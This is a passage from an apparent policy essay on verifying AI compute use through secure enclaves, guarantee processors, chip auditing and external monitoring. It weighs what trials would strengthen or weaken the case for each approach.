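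Gloria Z is more optimistic about enclaves and considers most of their security flaws fixable, but sees auditing the hardware as the largest problem, because outsiders cannot see how companies design and manufacture chips or who has had access to the keys. A separate guarantee processor has the same problem, because someone has to make it too. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Their gateway avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust, but the facility that later reruns the work still needs trustworthy computers.

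If independent teams with full physical access spent years attacking an accelerator's logging firmware and never managed to forge or omit an entry, the case for separate hardware would be weaker. The attacks on CPU enclaves since 2025 strengthen that case, although none of them broke the GPU's own attestation. The case for outside monitoring would be weaker if test teams could routinely hide training from traffic recorders and power meters. If they failed even when they knew exactly how the monitoring worked, seeing the code directly would matter less.

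Baker and colleagues suggest auditing finished chips by taking apart a random sample, layer by layer, and comparing them with the published design. Gloria Z points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan, and to keys derived from tiny physical differences between chips, which would leave less need to trust a manufacturer with copies of the keys. If rival parties examined the same chips in a successful trial and agreed that they matched the design, that would answer much of Gloria Z's concern. If the examiners missed faults that the organisers had planted, neither an accelerator's log nor a guarantee processor's certificate would be reliable evidence where a state could influence the manufacturer.
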